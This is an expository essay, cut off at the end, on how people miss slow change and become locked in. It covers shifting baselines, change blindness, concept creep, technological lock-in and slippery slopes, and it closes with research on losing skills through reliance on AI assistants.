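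People had stopped remarking on the weather, but it still made them feel worse. To check whether they had stopped because they had adapted, by buying warmer coats or air conditioners, and the weather no longer bothered them, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention it. Unusual cold in cold weeks and unusual heat in hot, humid weeks both worsened the mood of these posts, even after five to ten years of exposure.

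A moving baseline hides slow change in particular, because people who compare the present with it can feel how fast things are changing but not how much they have changed in total. If the temperature rises by *r* degrees a year and the baseline is on average *L* years old, today's temperature is always *r* × *L* degrees above the baseline. With a rise of 0.05 °C a year and a baseline four years old, the gap is 0.2 °C after ten years and still 0.2 °C after eighty, when the climate has warmed by 4 °C.

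Moore and colleagues did a similar calculation with a climate model and a high-emissions scenario. The United States becomes much hotter by 2100 relative to a fixed baseline, but relative to the moving baseline, the typical year is only slightly warmer than expected and about a quarter of years are cooler than expected. If public alarm fades this quickly, there is also less time to pass a law while people still care.

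The Twitter estimates are more precise for cold weather than for heat, and they concern weekly average temperatures, whereas floods and storms may be harder to get used to. Posts also show what people think is worth saying, not all that they know. Someone who no longer posts about a mild winter may still be able to say, if asked, that winters used to be colder. This may be why hardly any participants in the English bird survey had forgotten their own past, while American Twitter users seemed to forget theirs within a few years. The survey participants had to think back to when they were 18, which people seldom do in ordinary life.

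### Missing a change while watching it

People can also miss a slow change when noticing it would only require remembering the last few seconds. Psychologists call the failure to see a large change in a scene "change blindness". In the early experiments, the change always happened during an interruption, such as a blank screen, a blink or a cut in a film. In *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) removed the interruption and made the change slow.

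Participants watched a photograph for twelve seconds while one thing in it, such as the chimney of a house, faded in or out. They knew something would change, and afterwards they clicked where they thought it had. Other participants saw the first picture, then a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then the second picture. In a further experiment, an object changed colour. The table gives the share of changes that each group of nine to thirteen people located correctly.

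| How the picture changed | Object added or removed | Colour changed |
|---|---|---|
| Instantly | 97% | 92% |
| During a blank screen | 57% | 41% |
| Slowly, over 12 seconds | 64% | 31% |
| One picture only; people guessed what might change | 16% | 20% |

For objects, the difference between the slow change and the blank screen could be due to chance. For colours, people did worse when they could watch the entire change than when a blank screen hid it. The 31 per cent figure overstates how many changes people saw, because they can click on the right spot by luck. If those who saw nothing guessed as well as the guessing group did, people saw only about 14 per cent of the slow colour changes. Larger changes were no easier to find than smaller ones.

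A sudden change in a picture makes a flicker, which draws the eye. A slow change makes no flicker, although Simons and colleagues report that it was visible to anyone who happened to be looking at the right place. They suspect that confidence made people more likely to miss it, because people who expect a change to catch their eye don't try to memorise the picture, as they would if they knew a blank screen was coming.

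One woman in a pilot study realised that the changes were not catching her attention, so she began to study each picture at the start, close her eyes while it changed, and open them at the end. Quinn's self-torturer does much the same when he compares settings a hundred steps apart, and a long series of measurements lets a scientist make this kind of comparison too.

The laboratory changes took twelve seconds, so the results may not apply to a town that changes over twelve years. *A novel semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli* reports that there is little research on gradual changes, even in the laboratory. But the experiment does show that distraction and lack of interest are not the only reasons people miss slow changes, since its participants had nothing else to do.

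### When the category stretches

People can also fail to notice when something gets better. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 Harvard students a thousand dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some students. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had called purple at the start. Students who saw the same mix throughout kept judging the dots the same way.

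The effect persisted when the researchers told people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, and when they asked and paid people to be consistent. It also appeared in more serious judgments. When threatening faces became rare in a series of 800, people began to see a threat in faces they had earlier judged harmless. When people reviewed 240 research proposals as if they sat on an ethics board, they became stricter about doubtful proposals as plainly unethical ones became rarer.

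This could distort how someone sees a trend. In an invented example, an inspector checks 100 restaurant kitchens a year, and in the first year she fails the 50 that are dirty. Ten years later only 10 are that dirty, but her idea of "dirty" has widened, so she also fails 15 that she would once have passed. The number she fails has dropped from 50 to 25, so she believes half the problem remains when only a fifth does. Levari and colleagues suggest that something like this may be one reason most people think the world is getting worse. They did not test this, and there are other possible reasons, such as the news.

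Two of the less famous experiments matter more for slow change. In one, blue dots became rare abruptly for some people and gradually for others, and both groups began to call more of the doubtful dots blue. The effect therefore comes from how rare the cases are and has little to do with how slowly they become rare. In the other, blue dots became more common, and people grew *less* willing to call a doubtful dot blue. The second result is the one to worry about when a problem is growing, because people stop counting mild cases just as those cases multiply. A kitchen inspector, for example, would become more lenient as kitchens got dirtier.

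People don't always stretch a concept when examples of it become rare. In most studies where people search a picture for a target, they are more cautious about reporting rare targets and miss a larger share of them, as Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) acknowledge. A baggage screener who almost never sees a knife may therefore overlook one, rather than seeing too many as students do with rare blue dots. Some people, particularly older adults, don't seem to stretch concepts at all (Ammalainen and Eppinger, *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*).

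People also miss improvement outside the laboratory. The people whom Munteanu and colleagues surveyed in the Black Forest judged declining species more accurately than increasing ones, which they often believed were unchanged. Alleway and colleagues mention that a low baseline can lead people to treat an animal that returns to its former numbers as an invader, or to say that there are too many. Slow losses do go unnoticed, but these results are a reason to check the figures before assuming that everything is worse than it looks.

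### The lake that froze or didn't

One remedy is to present the figures differently. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues showed 799 Americans graphs of winters from 1939 to 2019 in Townsville, a fictional cold town where people skate on the lake. Some saw the average winter temperature for each year, and others saw only whether the lake had frozen. The researchers paired each temperature graph with a lake graph whose trend was equally strong. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work in 2025 as *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*.

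People who saw the lake graph rated the effect of climate change on the town 7.5 out of 10, while those who saw the temperatures rated it 6.6. The lake graph group also thought the temperature had changed more, although their graph did not show temperature. With records from five real lakes, the ratings were 7.76 and 6.71.

Liu and colleagues think that people see a sudden break in a yes-or-no record. In their second experiment, 73 per cent of people shown a yes-or-no lake graph reported a point where the pattern changed, compared with 56 per cent of those shown temperatures. The researchers had made the trend perfectly steady in both graphs, so neither contained such a point. People who reported a break also gave higher ratings for climate change.

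This isn't simply carelessness, because a statistical model that weighs the evidence correctly leans the same way. The model assumes that there is one break in the series and works out how likely each year is to be the one:

P(break in year *i*, given the data) ∝ P(data up to *i*, given the old pattern) × P(data after *i*, given the new pattern)

In the model, a temperature pattern has an average and a spread. When winters warm slowly, much of the warming can fit within the ordinary variation around the average, so no year stands out. The pattern for a freezing record has no separate spread, only a single number, the chance that the lake freezes. When mostly frozen winters give way to mostly open ones, the model can account for this only by a change in that number. When Liu and colleagues set the model's temperature variation much lower than the real variation, particular years began to stand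 out in the temperature record too.

Whether this corrects people's perception or adds a second error is debatable. It works partly by making people see a break that never happened. The experiments show that people give higher ratings, but they cannot show that those ratings are more accurate, because there is no correct answer to how much climate change has affected Townsville on a scale of 10. But lake ice does matter to people who skate or fish on it, and a graph that shows when they lost it gives them accurate information. Part of the effect may come from people caring about the ice. When Liu and colleagues replaced "froze" with a plain temperature label, the wording made some difference where the trend was faint, but little where it was clear.

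The participants spent about two minutes on the task and saw eighty years at once. Nobody has shown that they would stay impressed, or act on it, if they lived through the winters one at a time. A yes-or-no record also doesn't show change that happens far from its threshold. If a northern lake's winters warm from −15 °C to −8 °C, the lake still freezes every year and the record stays the same.

Water has a natural dividing line at its freezing point, but for most changes somebody has to choose one. Liu and colleagues recommend choosing a line and defining in advance what conditions would be unacceptable. This resembles Quinn's advice to the self-torturer, but has the practical advantage that checking the line doesn't depend on anyone's memory. For example, a town that has decided that every resident should be able to reach a shop without a car can check once a year whether this is still true.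 Such a check only shows that the town has already crossed a line. Whether measurements can warn of a threshold beforehand is a separate problem.

### From sparrows to machines

None of these studies asked people to compare life before and after a technology. Applying their findings to cars or AI assumes that people notice and remember changes in their tools as they do changes in birds or weather. This seems likely for noticing, since a slow change of either kind involves no sudden difference that would draw attention. It is less certain for memory, because people may remember their own habits, such as riding the tram, better than their surroundings, such as the number of sparrows in their garden, which most never counted.

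Researchers could test this question in the way Papworth's group proposed, by asking residents of different ages how often a tram or bus came in the year they turned 18 and comparing their answers with the old timetables. The same method would work for a skill if a school or employer has kept examination results from before the machine arrived.

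## How earlier steps make later ones hard to refuse or undo

Quinn's self-torturer gets the same offer every week, $10,000 for one more notch, but in most real series of small steps, each step changes the terms of the next. It may alter what the next one costs, which rules apply to it, or how much people want it. A man who bought a car when a tram stopped at the corner and cars were a luxury could easily have chosen not to. Thirty years later, his neighbour may remember the trams well and still buy a car because the shops have moved to the edge of town.

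### Two kinds of buyer

Lock-in occurs when leaving a chosen path is harder than staying on it, even if another path would have been better. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, set out the standard model of how this happens in a market.

In the model, two technologies, A and B, do the same job. Buyers arrive one at a time, take whichever is worth more to them at that moment, and never switch. Half of them, type R, have a natural preference for A, and the other half, type S, for B. Both technologies have *increasing returns*, which means that they become more valuable as more people adopt them, for instance because makers learn from experience. Let *p* be the amount by which an S-buyer prefers B when neither technology has any users, *s* the value that each earlier buyer adds, and *d* A's lead over B in number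 of buyers. She takes A once

*s* × *d* > *p*, or *d* > *p*/*s*

From then on both types buy A, and each purchase widens A's lead. The same happens with B if it gets far enough ahead that R-buyers choose it too.

Suppose that before anyone has bought either technology, an R-buyer values A at $10 and B at $5, while an S-buyer values A at $5 and B at $10. Each purchase of a technology makes it worth $2 more to later buyers. When A leads by two purchases, its lead is worth $4 to an S-buyer, which is less than her $5 preference for B, so she buys B. When A leads by three, its lead is worth $6, so she buys A. The first technology to lead by three therefore gets every later customer.

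The order in which three R-buyers and three S-buyers arrive can change what they buy, even though their tastes stay the same. If the R-buyers come first, all six end up with A. If the S-buyers come first, all six end up with B. If the two types alternate, the six split evenly and either A or B could still win.

The first few buyers matter most. In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, the lead moves up or down at random, like a gambler's winnings at coin-tossing, until it reaches one of the two limits. In this example, when A's lead is *d*, its chance of winning is (*d* + 3)/6. That chance starts at one half, rises to two thirds if the first buyer is an R, and to five sixths if the second is too. The lead takes nine buyers on average to reach a limit. Someone who knew every buyer's tastes but not their order of arrival could predict that one technology would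 win, but not which one.

Early adoption doesn't lock in a technology if further adoption makes it less attractive. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the model, Arthur (1983) gives the example of hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out. If one option gets too far ahead, buyers turn to the other, and the order in which early buyers arrived stops mattering. Two technologies can also share a market if the benefits of adoption level off soon enough.

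So far the winner has depended on luck, but this has done little harm because neither technology is better overall. The result can be worse if one improves faster. Suppose every buyer initially values A at $10 and B at $8, but each sale of A adds $1 to its value and each sale of B adds $3. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after her. The eleventh gets $20 of value from A, but B would have been worth $38 to her if the first ten had bought it instead.

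A payment of just over $2 to the first buyer would have led everyone to choose B. After ten sales of A, the next buyer would need just over $12 to choose B, and the three after that would need $9, $6 and $3, or about $30 in all. After twenty sales of A, the total rises to about $92. Arthur concludes that small subsidies can't revive a technology once the market has locked it out, and that large ones may just drive out its rival.

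The model leaves out one remedy because nobody in it owns a technology. A firm that owned B would accept a $2 loss on its first sale to win all the later ones.

### The typewriter keyboard

Economists have argued for forty years about whether real markets have locked in a bad technology, mainly using the typewriter as their example. David (1985) started the argument with *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Christopher Sholes began building his typewriter in the 1860s. The metal arms that carried its letters tended to jam when a typist struck keys in quick succession, so he rearranged the alphabetical keyboard to reduce the jams. In 1873 the gunmaker Remington took over production and completed the QWERTY layout. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rivals then brought out typewriters without these arms, some with an "Ideal" keyboard whose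 main row had ten letters that could spell more than 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of armless machines began offering QWERTY too.

David's explanation starts with touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and used Remington's keyboard from the beginning. A typewriter was worth much more to an office if it could hire someone who knew the layout. As offices bought more QWERTY machines, typists had more reason to learn QWERTY, which in turn gave offices more reason to buy it. Makers also adapted to typists, because they could change their keys cheaply and typists could not easily change their habits.

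David argued that the result was bad, citing the keyboard that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. US Navy experiments in the 1940s had reportedly shown that retraining typists to use it paid for itself within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. They retold the case for a wider audience in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). In a Navy experiment, fourteen typists spent 83 hours on Dvorak's keyboard and went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 per cent. Eighteen others took further training on QWERTY and gained 28 per cent. But the Navy's report compared the first and last tests for the Dvorak group, and the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. According to a later researcher,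 Dvorak had run the experiment himself.

That researcher, Earle Strong, ran a more careful test for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the Dvorak keyboard. After that, further training helped them less than it helped ten matched typists who had stayed with QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also found newspaper reports of typing contests from 1888 and 1889 in which other keyboards did well, so QWERTY won despite competition.

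Dvorak's layout may still be slightly better. West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, had eight experienced QWERTY typists type common pairs of letters on both keyboards, and the Dvorak layout was 4 per cent faster. If that held for ordinary typing, someone who spent 100 hours retraining would need about 2,500 hours of typing to make up that time, or five years at two hours every working day. Staying with QWERTY can therefore be sensible for people who already know it, even if beginners would do better to learn Dvorak.

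Whether that counts as lock-in depends partly on the definition. A reference article hosted by FindLaw uses the term only when a better option exists, people know about it, and switching is not costly. The keyboard clearly fails that test, but it is locked in under the broader definition used here because switching is costly. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, objects to counting only today's costs, because that treats the earlier choices as if they had been unavoidable. He adds that chance can decide which standard wins without the winner being any worse. Arthur mentions a fifteenth-century clock in Florence cathedral whose hands turn anticlockwise, and nobody is worse off because clockwise became the standard.

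David also thinks that, where such feedback exists, the burden of proof lies with those who say the market chose well. That is a fair reply to anyone who assumes it did. But his 1985 claim that QWERTY was "the wrong system" needed better evidence than the Navy's.

QWERTY was an excellent solution to jamming, so it was probably not an accident either. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) describes a test using Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, which has about 145,000 words. Typing the book on an early Remington would have used two neighbouring arms in succession only 146 times with QWERTY, against 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. This weakens the idea that the keyboard won by luck, but it is compatible with lock-in. Arthur thought that in the most common real cases, a technology suits the conditions of its time, and the conditions change only after people have built their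 habits and equipment around it.

David's account of why the makers converged on one keyboard has held up better than his claim that they converged on a bad one. There are few proven cases of a market settling on an inferior product. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) cites laboratory markets that Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan set up in 2009, in which they found no example of people staying with an inferior product. But laboratory participants don't have years of practice to lose. Nuclear power may be a stronger case than typing. Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) argues that light-water reactors dominate the market largely because the US Navy had developed them for submarines, even though experts consider other types better. By the time the alternatives were ready, light-water reactors had too long a head start.

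### How a standard loses its hold

People do abandon entrenched standards. In the 1980s most personal computers ran DOS, an operating system that users controlled by typing commands, and the programs already written for it gave new buyers a reason to choose it too. By 1996, as Liebowitz and Margolis point out, almost nobody used it any more. Those who moved to Apple's Macintosh had to throw out their DOS hardware, but those who moved to Windows could keep much of it, and most of their old programs still ran. Windows therefore didn't have to be much better than DOS to replace it. But Microsoft sold both systems, so customers who switched to Windows still depended on the same supplier.

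Some standards cannot be changed in stages. Arthur's simplest example of lock-in is the side of the road people drive on. No small reward would persuade one driver to change sides alone. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on a single Sunday morning in September 1967, after parliament ordered everyone to change at once.

### From one law to the next

Legislators can also make later steps easier for each other, often without meaning to. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) defines a slippery slope as any situation in which decision A, which you might like, materially increases the chance that *others* will bring about decision B, which you oppose. The risk remains even if a sensible line can be drawn between A and B, because the others may not draw it there.

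Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, uses the example of a gun register that might lead to confiscation, and takes no position on whether confiscation would be desirable. The table lists five of the possible routes from registration to confiscation.

| How registration might help confiscation | What the route needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| It lowers the cost, since police know which homes to search | Swing voters who object mainly to the cost | They object on principle |
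| It shifts attitudes, since people assume that an existing law has good reasons behind it | A reason that also supports confiscation | People see a different reason, such as solving crimes |
| It changes who holds power, since the paperwork puts some people off owning guns | Enough lost owners to weaken their vote | The law spurs the remaining owners to organise |
| It creates momentum, since its supporters now look like winners | Legislators who follow the apparent winner | A compromise gives both sides something |
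| It escapes notice because it is small | Many such steps, and nobody adding them up | A pressure group keeps count |

In a sixth route, one law triggers another. Courts would not let the police search every house for guns, but an entry in the register might give the police legal grounds to search a particular house. Volokh considers only this route and the first to be fairly plausible for guns.

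The first route depends on a minority who support the later step only if it is cheap. Suppose 30 voters in 100 want guns confiscated whatever it costs, 25 want it only if enforcement is cheap, and 45 are against it. A gun register that makes enforcement cheap would raise the vote for confiscation from 30 to 55, even though nobody has changed their mind about guns.

A slope can also form when the first step makes the middle position unattractive. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* (2022), a post on Volokh's blog, gives the example of a country where marijuana is legal and legislators consider a ban, with either light or harsh enforcement. Say that they belong to three equal groups:

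- The first group prefers legal marijuana, but if there is a ban, it wants harsh enforcement, because it dislikes laws that people ignore.
- The second prefers a lightly enforced ban, then legal marijuana, then a harshly enforced ban.
- The third prefers a harshly enforced ban, then a lightly enforced one, then legal marijuana.

The second and third groups pass a lightly enforced ban. The first and third then vote to enforce it harshly. Two of the three groups would have preferred legal marijuana to this outcome, and the second group has helped bring about the result it likes least. The majority's preferences are circular, like the self-torturer's, although no individual legislator's are.

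The result depends on the first group preferring both legal marijuana and harsh enforcement to light enforcement. If they had ranked light enforcement above harsh, the second vote would have failed. Volokh accepts that slippery slopes are unlikely among fully rational voters who have unlimited time and like an option less the further it lies from their favourite. A majority could also undo the harsh ban in a direct vote between it and legal marijuana. The ban therefore lasts only if nobody holds that vote, or if going back has become difficult.

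Even people who try to create a slippery slope can fail. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who wanted a total gun ban and called the American ban on assault weapons "purely symbolic". He hoped the ban would get the public used to regulation, and thought a handgun ban would never come without it. Congress let the assault weapons ban expire in 2004, and handguns are still legal.

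The fact that B follows A does not prove a slippery slope either. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments* describes a health official in Princeton who, in September 1993, denied that there was a "slippery slope" towards a total ban on smoking in public places, and said that the concern was minors' access to cigarette machines. Her commission later banned smoking in all public places, including restaurants and taverns. She was wrong about what would follow, but a growing dislike of smoking could have produced both measures. Showing a slope would require evidence that the first measure made the second more likely.

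People may also reject a good first step because they fear it will lead to a bad second one. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June* suggests that firm constitutional limits can help prevent this. A gun owner who trusts the courts to block confiscation can vote for a gun register without fearing that confiscation will follow.

### When the alternative is gone

A vote may be enough to repeal a law, but not to restore a closed railway. In Arthur's example, road and rail compete for freight, and each becomes cheaper per ton as it carries more. If road gets ahead, rail declines, as the tram lines did when people bought cars, and needs occasional subsidies to keep running. While it runs, a customer who regrets switching to road can return the following week. Once the company has closed the line, sold the land and dismissed the staff, the customer can't return unless someone builds a new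 railway.

Suppose a railway line costs $1 million a year to run and would cost $30 million to rebuild. At 5 per cent interest, rebuilding adds $1.5 million a year. A region that has the line should keep it as long as it is worth more than $1 million a year, but a region that has lost it should rebuild only if it would be worth more than $2.5 million a year. If the line's value is between those figures, whether the region has a railway depends on whether it had one before, an effect called hysteresis. A few bad years can therefore end a service that would have been worth having for decades afterwards, as may have happened in Ithaca.

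Edinburgh closed its old tram network in November 1956 and opened a new line in May 2014. The 14-kilometre line cost £776 million, or about £55 million a kilometre. Some of that money would have been spent even if the old network had stayed open, because it would have needed new track and vehicles by then. But after decades without trams, contractors also had to move pipes and cables before they could lay rails along Princes Street, where the old trams had run.

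## How relying on a tool wears away the skill to do without it

People can lose a skill gradually without noticing, whereas everyone who uses a railway line knows when it closes. Someone who has followed a satellite navigator for ten years may still believe she could cross the city with a map, and discover only when her phone dies that she can't. By then the navigator is harder to give up than when she bought it, so losing a skill is also a kind of lock-in.

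Here the driver is the share of a task that people hand to a machine, and the state is how well they can do the task without it. Their skill can be low because they have forgotten what they knew, or because they never learned it, since the machine did the exercises for them. Most of the recent evidence on AI concerns learning rather than forgetting.

### Fifteen minutes with an assistant

Grace Liu and Rachit Dubey, two of the researchers behind the lake ice graphs, later studied this question with other colleagues. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), they recruited 1,222 Americans online for three trials and randomly assigned them to work with or without AI.

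In the first trial, everyone worked on twelve fraction problems, which started with ones like 5/6 − 1/3 and got harder. One group had a chat assistant, GPT-5, beside the problems. The researchers had already given it the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave both groups the same three additional problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their score. The table shows how the groups did on the final three problems.

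| Trial | People analysed | Solved: earlier AI / no AI | Skipped: earlier AI / no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first trial is probably too large, because the researchers excluded people unevenly from the two groups. To compare only people who could do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, along with anyone who failed an attention check. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, since someone who couldn't add fractions could stay in by copying the AI's answers. That left more people who were weak at fractions in the AI group for the final problems. In the second trial, Liu and colleagues decided whom to drop using a test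 that everyone took before the AI appeared. They excluded about an eighth of each group, and the gap was 6 points, which is the better estimate.

The evidence that AI makes people give up sooner is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the second trial, the largest of the three, the difference in skipped problems could easily be due to chance. The differences were clearer in the first and third trials, but the first had uneven groups and the third was small.

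How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. In the second trial, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. The 27 per cent who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group, which never had AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant. The remaining 12 per cent said they hadn't used it at all, and they solved 89 per cent, well above the control group's 77 per cent, although neither group had help from AI. The non-users were probably more able or more determined from the start, even though the groups had scored about equally beforehand. The same may be true, to a lesser degree, of those who asked for hints.

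A quarter of an hour is too short a time to forget how to add fractions, though the AI group had missed some practice. Liu and colleagues suggest that the group had also got used to quick answers, so working a problem out alone felt like more effort than before. This would be a shifting baseline for effort, and it could reinforce itself, since each task handed to the AI would make it more tempting to hand over the next. The trials did not test this explanation. They also did not show whether the effect fades by the next day or grows over years of use, because participants faced the final problems immediately.

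### In the classroom

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested AI in ordinary mathematics lessons with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. They randomly assigned classrooms to practise with GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT; with GPT Tutor, which gave teacher-designed hints and held back the solutions; or with only their notes and textbook. All the pupils then took an exam without any aids.

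During practice, GPT Base raised grades by 48 per cent and GPT Tutor by 127 per cent. In the exam, pupils who had practised with GPT Base got grades 17 per cent lower than those who had never had AI, while pupils who had used GPT Tutor largely avoided this loss. Because pupils were randomly assigned to get hints or answers, this is much better evidence than the online trial that a tool's design makes a difference.

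*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by André Barcaui with 120 participants, in which those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than those who had studied without one. In another trial, run by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, professional software engineers who used AI to learn a new programming library scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz about it and did not finish significantly faster.

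Not every randomised study finds harm. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. All the students then immediately took a test without AI. Those who had been allowed to use AI earlier scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56 per cent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

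The results may differ because of what the students did with the AI. Both groups spent about the same time learning, but students with AI spent slightly less of it writing and slightly more reading and searching. The students also had to understand new material, which a chatbot can explain, whereas the people solving fractions had to practise a procedure. Only 9 per cent of the AI users mainly had the chatbot do the work. Contractor and Reyes found that these students handed in better essays on the day but wrote no better than the control group a week later. AI seems to harm learning mainly when it replaces the practice that builds the skill.

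People are poor judges of whether relying on a tool is weakening their own skill. According to The Hechinger Report, the Turkish pupils did not think ChatGPT had caused them to learn less. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had played a game with AI help had no reliable advantage when they later played without it, yet they rated their success in the unaided round higher than people who had never had help rated theirs. Those who did best with the AI tended to do worse alone. Outside observers can make the same mistake. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that predictions of people's later unaided speed at logic puzzles were too high when based on their speed with AI. Results stay good while the tool is available, even if the skill declines, so a school or an employer can assess the skill only by testing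 people without the tool.

### Experienced doctors

Pupils and online volunteers had little skill to lose, unlike the 19 doctors in Poland studied in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), who had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021, four centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the three months after, the figure was 22.4 per cent for examinations they did with the AI switched off.

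The data come from a trial that randomised the days on which centres used the AI once they had it, but Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations before and after it arrived, and that comparison was not randomised. Other things had also changed in between. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may look less carefully when they are busier, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

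Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, fewer than before they had any AI. Lost skill alone is hard to square with this result. This smaller difference could be due to chance. If it is real, either the doctors lost so much skill within three months that a working AI could not make up for it, or the patients and the workload had also changed.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects published objections to the study, including that the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly, as it should have if the doctors had become less skilled. The average did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43, and narrowly missed the usual standard of significance, which weakens this objection. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same. The study is a good reason to run a proper trial but weak evidence that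 experts lose skill this quickly.

### A model of skill and delegation

None of these studies lasted long enough to show where such losses would end. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to work this out with a mathematical model. Let *H* be people's skill, from 0 to 1, and *D* the share of tasks they delegate to AI. *K* is how good the AI is, on the same scale as skill. Skill changes according to

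d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

The first term describes learning. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, hence (1 − *D*). They learn faster if they already know something, hence (*H* + ε), where ε is a small number that lets a beginner get started. Learning slows as they approach mastery, hence (1 − *H*), and α sets its overall speed. The second term describes forgetting, which is faster when people delegate more and have more skill to lose, and β sets its overall speed.

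Delegation changes according to

d*D*/d*t* = γ(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + δ*D*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

The first term makes people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and less when it is worse. The second term represents imitation, with people delegating more when others do, where *D̄* is everyone's average delegation. The constants γ and δ set the strength of each effect, and the factor *D*(1 − *D*) slows both when almost nobody or almost everybody delegates.

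These equations have two stable outcomes, which makes the system *bistable*. In the first, people have full skill and delegate nothing. If the AI is even slightly worse than a fully skilled person, anyone who tries it on a few tasks gets worse results and goes back to doing them by hand, and the practice restores any skill they lost. In the second, people have no skill and delegate everything. Anyone who tries a task alone does it worse than the AI and hands it back, so they don't get the practice they would need to learn.

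A balance point lies between the two, and a small push from it can lead either way. With the constants that Park and colleagues list for their simulations and an AI at 0.9, this point is at a skill of about 0.96, with about 6 per cent of tasks delegated. People who have slightly less skill and delegate slightly more than this drift towards full dependence.

### Where the threshold comes from

In the plain equations, the balance point moves closer to the skilled outcome as the AI improves, and reaches it at a threshold of *K* = 1. Above that, the AI is better than the best human, nothing discourages people from delegating, and the skilled outcome is no longer stable.

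Park and colleagues nevertheless put it near 0.85, based on a simulation in which 100 imaginary people follow the same rules for 200 steps, with some random variation.

| AI capability | Average skill at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

The paper's title refers to a similar result in ecology, where giving a prey species more food can destabilise both the prey and its predators. When the researchers changed the constants one at a time, the threshold stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92. They attribute the gap between these figures and 1 to chance, which can push people past the balance point early.

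The starting conditions probably matter at least as much. The imaginary people begin with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate about a tenth of their tasks. With the chosen constants, delegation falls only if skill (*H*) is greater than the AI's ability (*K*) plus delegation (*D*). For an AI at 0.9 and delegation at 0.1, skill would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. These people therefore become fully dependent even without random variation, while people who started with full skill and almost no delegation would stay skilled. Treating 0.85 as a limit on how good an AI can safely be is misleading, because the value depends on how skilled people are and how much they delegate when they start using the AI.

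Park and colleagues miscalculated when they concluded from their model that lost skill is practically impossible to recover. They estimate that if everyone stopped using AI, skill would take about 2,000 steps to rise from zero to one half, and that a society that had delegated for a decade would need centuries. This assumes that people keep learning as slowly as complete beginners. In the researchers' own equation, learning speeds up as skill returns, and solving it gives about 92 steps. Skill halves in about 23 steps under full delegation, so relearning takes about four times as long as forgetting. People in the model stay dependent mainly because the AI is still available and better than they are, so they have no reason to start practising.

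### What the data can and can't support

To estimate how fast people forget, Park and colleagues took one figure from each of four fields:

- a 17 per cent loss after four sessions, from the Turkish pupils
- 21 per cent after 12 weeks, from the Polish doctors, whose detection rate fell by about a fifth
- 30 per cent after 36 months, from users of satellite navigation
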